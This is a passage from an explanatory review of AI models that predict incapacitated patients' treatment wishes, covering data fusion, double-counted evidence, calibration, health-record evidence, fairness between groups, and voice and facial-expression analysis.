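Fine-tuning, the method in the original P4 proposal, trains the model to predict the patient's text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, adjusting the model's parameters after each error. It can handle a long archive. However, Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that fine-tuning removes context, such as when the patient wrote something, to whom, and whether it was a joke. Engineers could meet part of this objection by including the date and recipient in the training text.

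The harder problem is that fine-tuning would favour the view that takes up the most text. In Marchegiani's example, Alice has belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she has often expressed that view. Lately she has told a close friend that she has doubts, but she still repeats the old view to her family because she fears their judgment. Earp and colleagues suggest training more times on important sources, but this would not help here because both views appear in recent private conversations.

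Prompting gives the model the patient's data without changing the model itself. Engineers put the data, followed by the question, into the prompt, which is the text a model reads before it answers. The prompt can include the patient's exact words and dates, but it can hold only a limited amount of text. The interviews in the simulation of 1,052 Americans averaged 6,500 words, whereas someone who writes 500 words of messages a day produces about 1.8 million in ten years.

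Marchegiani points out that those simulations used prompting, so their accuracy is not direct evidence for a fine-tuned P4. She expects fine-tuning to do worse. That is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than testing, and a fine-tuned model could learn from far more text than a two-hour interview contains.

The third way is to search the data when someone asks a question. Software cuts the archive into passages and gives each a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a doctor asks about a ventilator, the software turns the question into a vector, finds the closest passages and puts only those into the prompt. Marchegiani would leave out the prediction and show the family the passages themselves. Search can handle a huge archive and keep each passage's date, but it can miss relevant passages that don't mention ventilators, such as "I don't want to end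 up like Mum", which may be the most important thing a patient wrote on the subject.

If engineers put the chart, the messages and a written description of the patient's voice into one prompt, they are in effect doing early fusion with text.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An invented patient shows what can go wrong. Before looking at any personal data, a model gives a probability of 0.60 that he wants resuscitation. That makes the odds 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. Each piece of evidence then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how common such evidence is among people who want resuscitation, divided by how common it is among people who do not:

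new odds = old odds × *LR*₁ × *LR*₂ × …

His chart contains a note that he has "had enough of hospitals", and his messages to his brother have the same tone. The note and the messages each have a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so each halves the odds. Together they bring the odds to 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375, which is a probability of 0.27. The model now predicts that he would refuse, with a probability of 0.73.

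The multiplication is valid only if the note and the messages are independent, meaning that among people with the same wish, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Suppose instead that the doctor's note and the patient's messages to his brother both describe the same bad conversation with the doctor. They are then one piece of evidence, which should halve the odds only once. The odds become 0.75 and the probability 0.43, which is close to an even chance.

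Adding a voice recording in which he sounds a little flat, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9, would lower the probability from 0.27 to 0.25, or from 0.43 to 0.40. Whether the note and the messages share a source affects the prediction several times as much as the recording does.

A new data stream therefore helps only to the extent that it adds information the existing streams lack. A stream that predicts well alone may add nothing because the health record already contains the same facts, while a weaker stream may be worth including if it covers something the others don't.

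The common fusion methods don't solve this by themselves. Late fusion with equal weights would average the note's 0.43 and the messages' 0.43 to get 0.43, which is right if both come from one conversation but understates the evidence if they are independent. Palo and colleagues use a formula closer to the odds calculation. It raises the evidence from each stream to a power between 0 and 1, which represents the stream's reliability, and then multiplies the results. With a power of 0.5 for both the note and the messages, two halvings would count as one, which is correct for the single conversation. But their model calculates each power from that stream alone, so it cannot detect that this patient's messages repeat his chart. At best, it can learn how much the two usually overlap.

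A language model that reads both texts could in principle detect that they describe the same day, which would be an advantage over formulas that take only vectors as input. Researchers could test this by adding duplicate evidence to a patient's file.

Researchers look for overlap between data streams with ablations, in which they remove one stream and measure how much worse the predictions become. Guo did this for deaths in intensive care, using AUPRC, a score that is higher when a model finds the few patients who die without raising many false alarms. With all the data included, the model scored 0.83. Removing medications lowered the score by 0.03, and removing procedures lowered it by 0.19. Removing both lowered it by 0.34, more than the 0.22 or so expected if the two had contributed separately, because when only one was removed, the other partly made up for the loss.

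Removing bedside measurements such as vital signs did not make the predictions worse. Vital signs clearly matter to survival, so the other streams probably already reflected them, since doctors start treatments in response to bad vital signs. An ablation therefore measures what a stream adds to one particular combination of streams. If adding voice to a rich set of records and messages changed nothing, voice could still carry information about wishes. Guo also blanked out the data in a model that had already been trained, and a model trained without procedures from the start might have predicted better.

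### Missing, dominant and outdated data

Many patients will lack at least one type of data. *MoE-Health* (2025) reports that only 37.4% of admissions in MIMIC-IV, a large public database of American hospital records, had every type its model used. More would probably be missing when predicting treatment wishes, since many older patients have never posted anything online and few people have recordings of their voice on file.

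In the odds calculation, a missing stream leaves the odds unchanged. With a trained model, engineers can fill the gap with a placeholder value or use masking, which makes the model ignore the gap. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Mendes, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods for predicting cancer survival. For kidney cancer, with clinical data, images and gene activity combined, masking gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for survivors and for those who died) of 81.2%, against 75.2% with placeholders. For lung cancer, with clinical data alone, placeholders did better, with 66.0% against 61.6%. Mendes and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from which values were missing.

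Learning from missing data would be a problem when predicting a patient's wishes, though it may be harmless in a cancer study. A model might find that people without social media accounts refuse resuscitation more often, and then use a woman's lack of an account to predict that she would refuse it.

Another remedy is to hide streams at random during training so the model learns to predict without them. Palo and colleagues found that this raised the average AUROC with missing streams from 0.786 to 0.812 on their validation data. Even so, *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (2025) found that missing streams could shift the importance of the inputs overall, so the same clinical note might count for more in one patient than in another.

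A damaged data stream can be worse than a missing one, because the model has to detect the damage. When Palo and colleagues added moderate noise to heart tracings, the average reliability their model assigned them correctly fell from 0.45 to 0.36. But under severe noise it rose to 0.51, higher than for clean tracings. Voice recordings from a noisy ward could cause the same kind of error.

A model can also come to rely on one stream and neglect the others. *MuteBench* (2026), a benchmark for incomplete physiological data, notes that training tends to favour some streams even when no data is missing. If one stream quickly reduces the model's errors, learning to use the others brings less improvement. Sometimes the favoured stream really is better. With personal archives, the concern is that a stream could be favoured simply because it is larger, so that ten thousand messages about work and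 football outweigh three notes from a palliative care doctor.

Designers also have to decide how to account for time. Lu and Nemati let their model learn how fast to discount old measurements. Mendes and colleagues gave theirs the logarithm of the time elapsed, which compresses long intervals. If time is in days, going from one day to one week changes the input about as much as going from one year to four.

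An old statement can be better evidence of a patient's wishes than a recent one, whereas yesterday's blood pressure is worse evidence than today's. Something a woman wrote eight years ago, after months of caring for her dying father, may be a better guide than an irritable message from last week. A rule for giving older data less weight would therefore be useless here if it were learned from intensive care data. Researchers would have to ask the same people about treatment repeatedly, over years, and see which of their earlier statements still held.

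### Calibration

Families and doctors would act on the probability itself, so the model needs to be well calibrated. This means that among all the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of wanting resuscitation, about 70% do want it. Counting evidence twice damages calibration. For the invented patient, it lowers the probability from 0.43 to 0.27, and his family would reasonably treat those two numbers very differently.

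The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the predictions into groups by how confident the model was, and compare its average confidence in each group with the share it got right:

error = sum over groups of (share of patients in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its predictions for 50 patients, and 40 are correct. It assigns 60% confidence to its predictions for another 50, and 30 are correct. Its confidence is 10 points too high for the first group and accurate for the second, so the error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points.

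Fusion can make a model better at ranking patients but worse calibrated. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) used intensive care records and chest X-rays to identify 25 medical conditions. The best standard fusion model had a higher average AUROC than a model using records alone (0.739 versus 0.681), but also a higher average calibration error (2.08 versus 1.42 points). Both average errors are small, but errors were much larger for less common conditions.

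They also tested a safeguard in which the model passes its most uncertain cases to a doctor. Averaged over different cut-offs, the model's AUROC on the cases it kept was 0.705, lower than on all cases together, so its uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors. This would matter a great deal for a model of patient intent, because ignoring uncertain predictions works only if the model is uncertain about the patients it gets wrong.

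Calibration also depends on the method of fusion. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities*, a 2026 audit of cancer survival models, found that models with a gate tended to be better calibrated than models that simply joined the vectors. Calibration was worst in a group of brain tumours, where 42 of 55 checks failed, even though the models ranked patients most accurately in that group.

Engineers can correct a miscalibrated model if they know enough people's real answers. If it predicts 27% and the true share is 43%, they can adjust its output. For treatment wishes, those answers would come from competent volunteers, so a correction that works for them could still be wrong for patients in intensive care, whose records and messages may overlap in different ways.

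### What fusion has gained in clinical prediction

Fusion usually improves clinical predictions, though the gain ranges from large to none. Palo and colleagues tested how well their model predicted death within 48 hours from structured records, physiological measurements over time, chest X-rays and text. Its AUROC averaged 0.743 with one of these four streams, 0.805 with two, 0.843 with three and 0.869 with all four, so each added stream helped less than the one before.

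How much a new kind of data adds also depends on how well the model uses the data it already has. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) tested two models with and without chest X-rays. Adding X-rays raised the weaker model's score from 0.760 to 0.819, but raised the stronger model's only from 0.825 to 0.835. A study that adds social media to a crude model of the health record could therefore report a large gain when a better model would have done as well with the record alone.

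Mendes and colleagues show the same effect by removing information. They added images and gene activity to clinical data, then repeated the test without the tumour's stage, a measure of how far the cancer has spread.

| Cancer and clinical data available | AUROC, clinical data alone | AUROC, with images and gene activity |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney, all clinical data | 0.862 | 0.826 |
| Kidney, stage hidden | 0.630 | 0.747 |
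| Lung, all clinical data | 0.716 | 0.760 |
| Lung, stage hidden | 0.582 | 0.712 |

For kidney cancer, the extra data made predictions slightly worse when the stage was known, although the drop is within the variation between test runs. When the stage was hidden, the same data improved predictions a lot. In predicting a patient's wishes, a clear statement about treatment would be the closest equivalent to the tumour's stage. If a patient has made one, voice and social media might add only noise. These sources could help most with patients like S, the young woman who left no instructions, provided that they contain anything relevant.

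Using every available stream is not always best. *Integration of clinical, pathological, radiological, and transcriptomic data improves prediction* tested every combination of four streams for patients on immunotherapy for lung cancer. The best prediction of death within a year used every stream except the tissue slides and had an AUROC of 0.81. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (2025) also found that performance did not rise steadily with the number of streams, although predictions were best for patients with complete data.

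Lu and Nemati's study tested its model on new patients as they arrived, which is unusual. Adding X-rays to health records raised the AUROC for predicting whether a patient would be put on a ventilator within 24 hours from 0.752 to 0.860, but these figures are uncertain because only 14 of the 247 patient stays involved a ventilator. At the chosen alarm thresholds, the model with X-rays raised far fewer false alarms but caught only 39% of the cases, compared with 74% for the model using records alone.

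They also excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders. This makes sense when the aim is to predict respiratory failure, but it removes some of the people whose wishes would be most interesting here. Predicting who will die or deteriorate is a different task from predicting what someone wants. Two patients whose X-rays show the same fluid in the lungs may want opposite things. Hospitals also routinely record deaths and ventilator use, so Guo could train on more than 90,000 stays, but no hospital has a reliable record of what each patient wanted. A fused model of survival could still help indirectly by supplying the prognosis that a prediction of wishes has to start from.

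Nobody appears to have combined health records, voice, facial expression and social media to predict treatment wishes. The prototypes by Starke and colleagues and by Thiha and colleagues come closest, but they used survey data, choices in scenarios and written words rather than audio or video.

A proper test would need all four kinds of data from the same people, along with their answers to questions about treatment. The four kinds can be used alone or together in 15 ways, and researchers would have to confirm the best combination on new people, because the highest of 15 scores will overstate how well that combination predicts. If adding voice corrected 9% of all predictions and made another 6% wrong, accuracy would rise by three percentage points, and researchers would need roughly 1,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain.

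## What can years of health records add?

Hospitals already hold health records, and parts of them are meant to document what patients want. The most informative entries are notes of goals-of-care conversations, in which a clinician talks with a patient or surrogate about what treatment should achieve. These notes often include the patient's reasons, whereas a resuscitation order records only whether to attempt CPR. Records also list treatments the patient accepted or refused. Free-text notes by nurses, social workers and family doctors may contain remarks that nobody filed as a treatment preference.

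Some records contain advance directives, but these directives typically cover resuscitation, breathing tubes and hospital admission (Balch, Chatham and colleagues, 2024, *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*). They leave out harder choices, such as whether to accept a feeding tube or months on a ventilator.

Records of goals-of-care conversations are also scattered across different types of notes. In *Classification of Documented Goals of Care Among Hospitalized Patients*, Auriemma, Song and colleagues (2024) examined the records of 109 patients at three University of Pennsylvania hospitals, all with a predicted chance of at least 50% of dying within six months. For each patient, two doctors read every note from six months before admission to six months after. They found 338 goals-of-care conversations, of which only 35% were in notes meant for advance care planning. Another 25%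 were in inpatient progress notes and 14% in notes by consulting specialists.

Twenty-four of the 109 patients had no goals-of-care conversation in their records. *Successful Strategies for Operationalizing Goals-of-Care Documentation* (Gonzales, Safabakhsh and colleagues, 2025) explains that such gaps occur either because nobody held the conversation or because somebody held it and did not record it. A model that reads only the record cannot tell which happened.

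### Finding a patient's wishes in the notes

Nobody has time to read a year of notes in an emergency, so researchers have given the job to language models. In *Assessment of a zero-shot large language model*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two models on the records of 617 hospital patients with chronic, life-limiting illness. They had trained the first, a small BERT-type model, on 4,642 notes in which people had marked the conversations by hand. The second, Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.3, received only instructions. The results were almost identical, with an AUROC of 0.981 for the trained model and 0.979 for Llama, so a hospital could skip the hand-marking.

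The conversations made up less than 1% of the text and appeared in only 7 to 10% of the notes. When the target is this rare, the F1 score is more informative than those nearly perfect scores. It combines precision (the share of flagged notes that contain a conversation) with recall (the share of real conversations that the model finds). Both models reached 0.83. If precision and recall were equal, and 80 of 1,000 notes contained a conversation, a model would find about 66 of them, miss about 14 and wrongly flag about 14 others. Missing a note does little harm if the patient repeated the same wish in other notes, but the missed note may contain the patient's only statement.

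Finding a conversation in the records is easier than extracting what the patient wanted from it. In *Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information*, Ekbote, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) had a language model from Mistral summarise 100 goals-of-care notes under four headings, and told it to answer "Not stated" when the information was missing. They then converted the model's answers and nurses' answers into vectors and measured their similarity, with 1 as the highest score. The model scored 0.814 for resuscitation status, 0.781 for completed documents, 0.770 for the patient's priorities and 0.609 for who should decide if the patient could not.

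This similarity is a poor test of correctness. "Wants CPR" and "does not want CPR" share most of their words and can have similar vectors, although they call for opposite actions. A comparison on 20 of the notes is easier to interpret. A hospital doctor who did not know which summaries came from the model rated the model's summaries 3 out of 5 on average and the nurses' summaries 4. Both the Mistral model and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

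Even with better models, some notes will be hard to classify because doctors interpret them differently. Auriemma and colleagues had pairs of doctors sort each conversation by its main goal: comfort, maintaining or improving function, extending life, or unclear. The pairs agreed 75% of the time, and 52 of the 338 conversations were ultimately classified as "unclear". Often the patient had two goals at once, or a goal that depended on how the illness progressed. Software that reduces a note to a single category leaves out any such condition, which may be what the family needs to know.

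Software also has to keep track of who was speaking. One of the researchers' examples of the goal of extending life is a note about a husband who told doctors to do whatever they could to keep his wife alive. If a model records this as the wife's wish, it treats a surrogate's view, with the errors surrogates make, as independent evidence of what the patient wants.

Extracting reasons as well as decisions would help, because reasons can apply to situations that nobody discussed. Greene, Broadwater and colleagues (2025) used language processing to check the notes of patients who had died of cancer for eight components, including the patient's goals, fears and understanding of the illness. A refusal is better evidence of what the patient wants if the patient understood the prognosis.

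### What a sequence can show

A man with chronic lung disease might have a record containing one line from 2018, "declines ventilation". That line alone doesn't show whether he thought hard about it or answered a hurried question on a form. A longer record could show more. In 2019 he spends nine days on a ventilator and tells a nurse that he would never go through it again. In 2021 he refuses a breathing tube but accepts oxygen through a mask, and in 2024 he gives a new doctor the same answer. The later entries show that he still held his view six years on, after experiencing the treatment and changing doctors, and that his refusal doesn't extend to oxygen through a mask.

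If he had instead accepted a ventilator in 2019 and later told staff he was glad of it, a model should give the 2018 refusal little weight.

Changes of this kind are common in serious illness. Among the 77 patients in Pennsylvania with more than one recorded conversation, 66 later had a different goal, which for 49 of them was comfort. At the first conversation, only three of 85 patients had comfort as their goal. People change their minds earlier in an illness too. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which more than a third of outpatients with advanced lung, heart or kidney disease changed their preference about CPR or ventilation within a year.

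Balch and colleagues say the usual practice is to treat a patient's last stated wish as the true one. That seems sensible for a patient who talks to doctors every week and learns more each time. But some of the shift towards comfort care may come from doctors who have stopped offering other treatment, or from relatives who took over after the patient lost capacity. A model would need data on who spoke and what the options were at each step.

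No study seems to have tested whether ten years of records predict wishes better than the latest entry alone. The people with the longest sequences of records have also been ill the longest. Patients who died during the Pennsylvania study had a median of four conversations on record, compared with one for survivors. A healthy 26-year-old like S might have none.

### When the order and the wish disagree

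A resuscitation order is the easiest entry for software to read, but it can be a poor guide to what the patient wants. For *Failure to Engage Hospitalized Elderly Patients and Their Families*, Heyland, Barwich and colleagues (2013) interviewed 278 patients at 12 Canadian hospitals in 2011 and 2012. The patients were on average 80 and at high risk of dying within six months. Their wishes agreed with the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time, a widely cited finding that Sviri and colleagues repeat.

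Each patient chose full treatment including CPR, full treatment without CPR, comfort care only, or a mixture of these, or said they were unsure. A nurse checked the chart immediately afterwards. Of these patients, 199 had both a preference and a written order, and the two matched in about 60 cases. Fifty-six wanted comfort care only, but the charts contained nine orders for comfort care, so at least 47 of those 56 patients had the wrong order.

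Another 77 patients had stated a preference but had no written order. Most hospitals attempt resuscitation by default in that situation, yet only 12 of the 77 wanted full treatment including CPR. A do-not-resuscitate order is some evidence of a wish, because somebody had to decide to write it, but a missing order is hardly any evidence. A model that treats a missing order as a "yes" to CPR will count the hospital's default as the patient's choice.

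The 30.2% cannot be compared directly with the 68% for surrogates, because Heyland and colleagues offered several options where most surrogate studies asked yes-or-no questions, and they counted a near miss as a mismatch. They also checked the charts within days of admission, and doctors may have corrected some orders later in the stay. Practice may also have improved since 2012. But most of the errors were towards more treatment than patients wanted, so collecting more orders of the same kind would not average them out.

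The treatments a patient received are an even less direct guide to what the patient wanted. *Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes* (Auriemma, Song and colleagues, 2025), a second study of the Pennsylvania patients, divided their records into 398 periods between conversations and compared the care in each period with the patient's latest recorded goal. Care matched the goal in 50% of periods and conflicted with it in 19%. In 32%, the researchers could not tell. Reviewers agreed 95% of the time about what the care was meant to achieve but only 75% of the time about the patients' goals, so the doctors' aims were evidently easier to work out from the notes.

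The same procedure can also serve different goals. Doctors drained abdominal fluid from some patients to relieve pain as part of comfort care, and from others to find the cause of shock while trying to save their lives. The billing code would be the same in both cases.

Past choices depend on circumstances too. Suppose a woman's record shows that she declined dialysis. She may dislike the idea of living on a machine. Or perhaps her doctor advised against it, the nearest clinic was two hours away, or she could not afford to miss work three days a week. Records rarely list the options that nobody offered, so a model would tend to treat all these cases as the same preference.

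Health records also reflect local practice. Sviri and colleagues describe a study of 5,021 patients aged 80 or over in intensive care units across 21 European countries. Doctors withheld or withdrew life-sustaining treatment from 27.2% of them, less often in southern and eastern Europe than in the north. Patients' wishes may explain some of that difference, but Sviri and colleagues also mention law, religion and national wealth. If a model were trained on records from one region and used in another, its predictions of individual patients' wishes could reflect the first region's medical practice instead.

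### Predicting death and predicting wishes

Developers have mostly used health records to predict what will happen to patients. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 studies, 51 of which predicted death or survival. The rest dealt with topics such as hospital use, symptoms and communication. None of the review's six categories covered predicting what patients want.

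Health records are much better suited to forecasting death than to forecasting wishes, but even forecasts of death need to be treated with caution. The 109 patients in Pennsylvania were in the study because a model had given about half of them a 50 to 74% risk of dying within six months, and the other half a risk of at least 75%. At those risks, at least 68 deaths would be expected, but the researchers counted 50 and lost track of seven patients. Sviri and colleagues say that statistical models of survival also work poorly for very old patients in intensive care, because their health varies so much.

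Doctors tend to discuss resuscitation with patients they expect to die, so a model trained to predict do-not-resuscitate orders could score well just by identifying who is dying. A model that predicts death well can therefore appear to predict patients' wishes.

Balch and colleagues suggest a target somewhere in between, which is how patients would rate their own lives after a treatment. They argue that a model that could predict this could also predict whether the patient would prefer to have the treatment. They reviewed 68 studies that used machine learning to predict such ratings, mostly after orthopaedic operations. The median of the best AUROCs was 0.77, and the most useful input was usually the patient's own rating beforehand, which an unconscious patient cannot give. A high predicted rating also doesn't always mean the patient would want the treatment. Someone may refuse a blood transfusion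 on religious grounds while expecting to feel well after it. People who adapt to a disability may rate their lives highly even though they would have refused, in advance, the treatment that left them with it.

### The project at Harborview

Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad is trying to build a predictor of patients' preferences from existing hospital records. He works with the trauma department at Harborview Medical Center, a public hospital in Seattle. In *Should an AI copy of you help decide*, a feature for Ars Technica, Belanger (2025) writes that Ahmad's models use injury severity, medical history, prior medical choices and demographic information. Ahmad hopes eventually to predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time.

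In October 2025 the work was still in what Ahmad called the conceptual phase, and no patients had enrolled or interacted with the models. A spokesperson for UW Medicine, which includes Harborview, told Belanger that any launch would require a multi-stage review. Ahmad hoped to run tests at UW Medicine's sites over the following five years and thought that use with patients could be more than a decade away, if it ever happened. There appears to be no later public report of enrolment.

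Two-thirds accuracy is a modest target, close to the 68% that surrogates achieve and the 65% that always answering "yes" would have scored on the Swiss question about CPR. Accuracy depends heavily on the inputs. Injury severity mainly helps to predict survival, and demographic facts describe a group rather than the individual patient. Of the four inputs, prior medical choices are the most direct evidence of what the patient wants, but many people who arrive at a trauma centre after an accident will have made few relevant ones.

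Those choices may also be out of date. Ahmad gives the example of a pregnant woman on a ventilator after an accident, whose old records show she once asked not to be kept on one. A partner might know she would now want to stay on it. Records that include the pregnancy would at least give the software evidence that her earlier request may no longer apply. Later versions of Ahmad's models might also use recorded conversations with doctors and text messages supplied by relatives.

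Ahmad plans to check predictions by asking patients who recover, which leaves out everyone who dies. Emily Moin, an intensive care doctor in Pennsylvania, told Belanger that hospitals would most want such a tool for patients who have no surrogate and cannot communicate. Nobody can learn what these patients would have wanted, so nobody could measure how often the model was wrong about them or whether it was biased. If a predictor is only as accurate as surrogates, it would also make the most difference for these patients. Teva Brender, a hospital doctor in San Francisco, suggested that AI might help more by improving the prognostic information that families receive.

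### Fairness between groups and between moral outlooks

*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) cites research in which Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. Ahmad attributes this to both historical mistrust and cultural differences in what people want at the end of life. A model trained on these orders would treat being Black as a predictor of wanting resuscitation, without capturing the reasons.

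A hypothetical example shows why the reason for the difference matters. Suppose that in two hospitals, 40% of white patients and 20% of Black patients with the same illness have a do-not-resuscitate order. In the first hospital, 40% of both groups would refuse CPR, but doctors talk less with their Black patients, and half of Black patients' refusals never reach the chart. In the second, the orders match what patients want. A model trained in either hospital would predict refusal for 40% of white patients and 20% of Black patients. Those rates would be right for each group as a whole in the second hospital. In the first, the model would miss half of the refusals by Black patients, who would then receive CPR they did not want.

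Programmers could force the model to predict refusal equally often for both groups, a standard called demographic parity. That would help in the first hospital but do harm in the second, where it would erase a real difference in values. Ahmad calls this "moral homogenization". Removing race from the inputs would not solve the problem either, because address, insurance and language carry much of the same information.

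He would prefer to separate legitimate causes of a difference, such as cultural values, from illegitimate ones, such as poor documentation. The orders alone are not enough to do this, since they look identical in both hospitals. It requires asking patients from each group what they want and comparing their answers with their charts, as Heyland and colleagues did. But 94.6% of their participants were white, and they excluded 179 patients who spoke neither English nor French, so their study cannot show whether the gap between orders and wishes is wider for minorities. Developers rarely check for such differences. Zaidi and colleagues found that 105 of the 121 studies they reviewed did not address fairness between groups.

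Equal error rates would not satisfy Ahmad, because he considers some errors worse than others. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse CPR, the patient may die, whereas doctors and family can still review a wrong prediction of consent. He would therefore penalise wrong predictions of refusal more heavily. Suppose they count as *k* times as bad, and the model gives a probability *p* that the patient would refuse. Recommending against CPR then has an expected cost of *k*(1 − *p*), and recommending CPR has an expected cost of *p*. Recommending against it is better only if

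*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

With *k* = 1 the threshold is 50%. With *k* = 4 it is 80%, and with *k* = 9 it is 90%.

Choosing *k* is a moral judgement. Sviri and colleagues cite a study in which most of the seriously ill patients considered needing a breathing tube or a feeding tube to live as bad as death or worse. Someone with that view might consider weeks of unwanted life support the worse error and want a *k* below 1. A high *k* for everyone would also preserve the pattern Heyland and colleagues found, in which patients mostly got more treatment than they wanted. The weight could vary between patients, but then the model would have to predict that too.

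More broadly, Ahmad objects that two patients with identical charts may reason about death quite differently, one from personal independence and the other from family or religious duty. He thinks that treating them alike because their data look alike would ignore what matters most to them. He contrasts the Western emphasis on individual choice with Confucian ethics, in which families usually decide together, and with the Islamic practice of consultation between patient, family and doctors. In such settings, he thinks an AI system might help more by supporting the family's discussion than by predicting a single preference.

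Not everyone from a Confucian or Muslim background would want that, so a model that assigned patients a moral outlook by religion or ethnicity would repeat the mistake of judging individuals by their group. A note that this patient wanted her eldest son to decide, or wanted him kept out of it, would be better evidence. In the test by Ekbote and colleagues, the language model scored lowest on the item about who should decide.

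## What can voice and facial expression add?

Recordings preserve the pauses, tone of voice and facial expressions that a transcript leaves out, and a model of patient intent could use them in two ways. Doctors could record patients who still have decision-making capacity, and software could look for hesitation, fear or conviction in how they speak. Or a hospital could use much the same technology with patients who can no longer speak for themselves, to look for signs of pain, distress, assent or refusal at that moment.

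Suppose a doctor asks a man with heart failure whether he would accept a ventilator. He is silent for five seconds, then says "I suppose so" in a flat voice. Three years later he is unconscious. The recording might reasonably lower a model's estimate of the chance that he wants the ventilator, but it does not show why he paused. He may have had doubts about the ventilator, been upset by the subject, or not heard the question properly. The doctor could have found out by asking, so software that detects hesitation would probably do most good during the conversation, while the patient can still explain it.

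Suppose a woman with advanced dementia has pneumonia, and she grimaces and pulls at her oxygen mask. Software might correctly detect that she is distressed, but her distress does not mean she would have refused treatment. The strap may be too tight, and when she had capacity she may have been willing to put up with a few bad days for a good chance of recovery. Her distress is still a reason to act, and nurses can loosen the strap, treat her pain or try a different mask without predicting her earlier wishes.

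Facial movements can also occur without awareness. Patients in a vegetative state sometimes grimace, cry or smile by reflex. Software might therefore label S, the young woman whose family disagree about her feeding tube, as in pain or content, and her husband and parents could easily mistake the label for her opinion.

### When present behaviour conflicts with earlier wishes

Philosophers have mostly debated this conflict using cases of dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if Margo had years earlier signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's. He distinguishes her interest in pleasant experiences from her "critical interests", meaning her convictions about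 what makes her life as a whole go well. Margo can still enjoy her days but can no longer form a view of her whole life. Dworkin concludes that respect for her autonomy requires following the earlier document.

Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people who sign such documents often know little about what living with dementia is like, and cannot change their minds once they find out. She would give more weight to the patient's current experience. Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between the two in 1999. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, which means thinking them important and not merely wanting them, even when they need help to act on those values. Where that ability remains, she thinks their present values should guide their care.

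A camera would be somewhat useful on Dresser's view, because signs of pleasure and distress matter directly. It would be less useful on Jaworska's, because a smile does not show whether the patient values something or just enjoys it. Dworkin would also want Margo to be comfortable, but her smile would not change his view on whether to follow her advance directive.

A Dutch case shows how hard it can be to interpret a patient's movements and expressions. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had asked for euthanasia in writing. The doctor had put a sedative in her coffee, but she stirred during the procedure and relatives held her down. Prosecutors argued that the doctor should have tried harder to find out whether she still wanted to die. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019. A distress detector could have detected that the woman moved and grimaced,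 but not whether she was refusing to die or reacting drowsily to a needle.

This disagreement affects how engineers should build a model. Suppose a woman's old messages suggest a probability of 0.8 that she would refuse antibiotics, while a model that analyses her contented face gives 0.2. The average, 0.5, estimates neither what she would have chosen nor how content she is. Engineers who chose the weights would also be settling the argument between Dworkin and Dresser without anyone noticing. It would be better to report the two results separately and let the surrogate and doctors decide how much each should count.

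### From a recording to a score

Software first turns a recording into measurements. For voice, these include pitch (how many times per second the vocal folds vibrate), loudness, speaking rate, and the number and length of pauses. They also include small changes in the timing (*jitter*) and strength (*shimmer*) of successive vibrations, which people may hear as roughness or trembling. Zolnoori (2026), in *Developing a Multimodal Screening Algorithm for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Early Dementia*, also measures features of the conversation, such as how long patients take to respond and how often patient and nurse talk over each other. Many newer systems skip these hand-picked measurements and give the sound to a neural network already trained on a large collection of speech.

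In video, software finds the face in each frame, marks points around the eyes, nose and mouth, and estimates how strongly certain muscles have moved. Most systems use the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers each small facial movement, or action unit. Action unit 4, for example, is lowering the brow.

Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, published the formula of their system, which makes it a good example. It adds up six movements:

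pain = 0.25 × brow lowering + 0.25 × lid tightening + 0.20 × cheek raising + 0.15 × nose wrinkling + 0.10 × upper lip raising + 0.05 × lip corner pulling

The system measures each movement against the patient's resting face, which it records in the first few seconds. It rescales the total to between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by a number that depends on the emotion another program has detected, from 0.7 for "happy" to 1.3 for "angry". A rescaled total of 0.5 would become roughly 6.5 out of 10 for a patient who looks angry and 3.5 for one who looks happy. Someone who smiles politely at the nurse through the pain would therefore get a lower score. A patient who is already in pain during the first few seconds would also get a lower score, because the system treats the pained face as normal.

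Most other systems learn their weights from examples that people have labelled. Some labels come from patients, who rate their own pain or fill in a questionnaire about their mood. Others come from observers, and a model trained on those learns to predict an observer's judgement. If nurses judged pain partly by looking at the face, a model that analyses the same face will agree with them partly because it uses some of the same evidence.

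### Detecting pain from faces

In the laboratory, software can distinguish strong pain from no pain fairly well. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* describes a 2022 model that was right 73.2% of the time for volunteers exposed to painful heat. Guessing would be right half the time.

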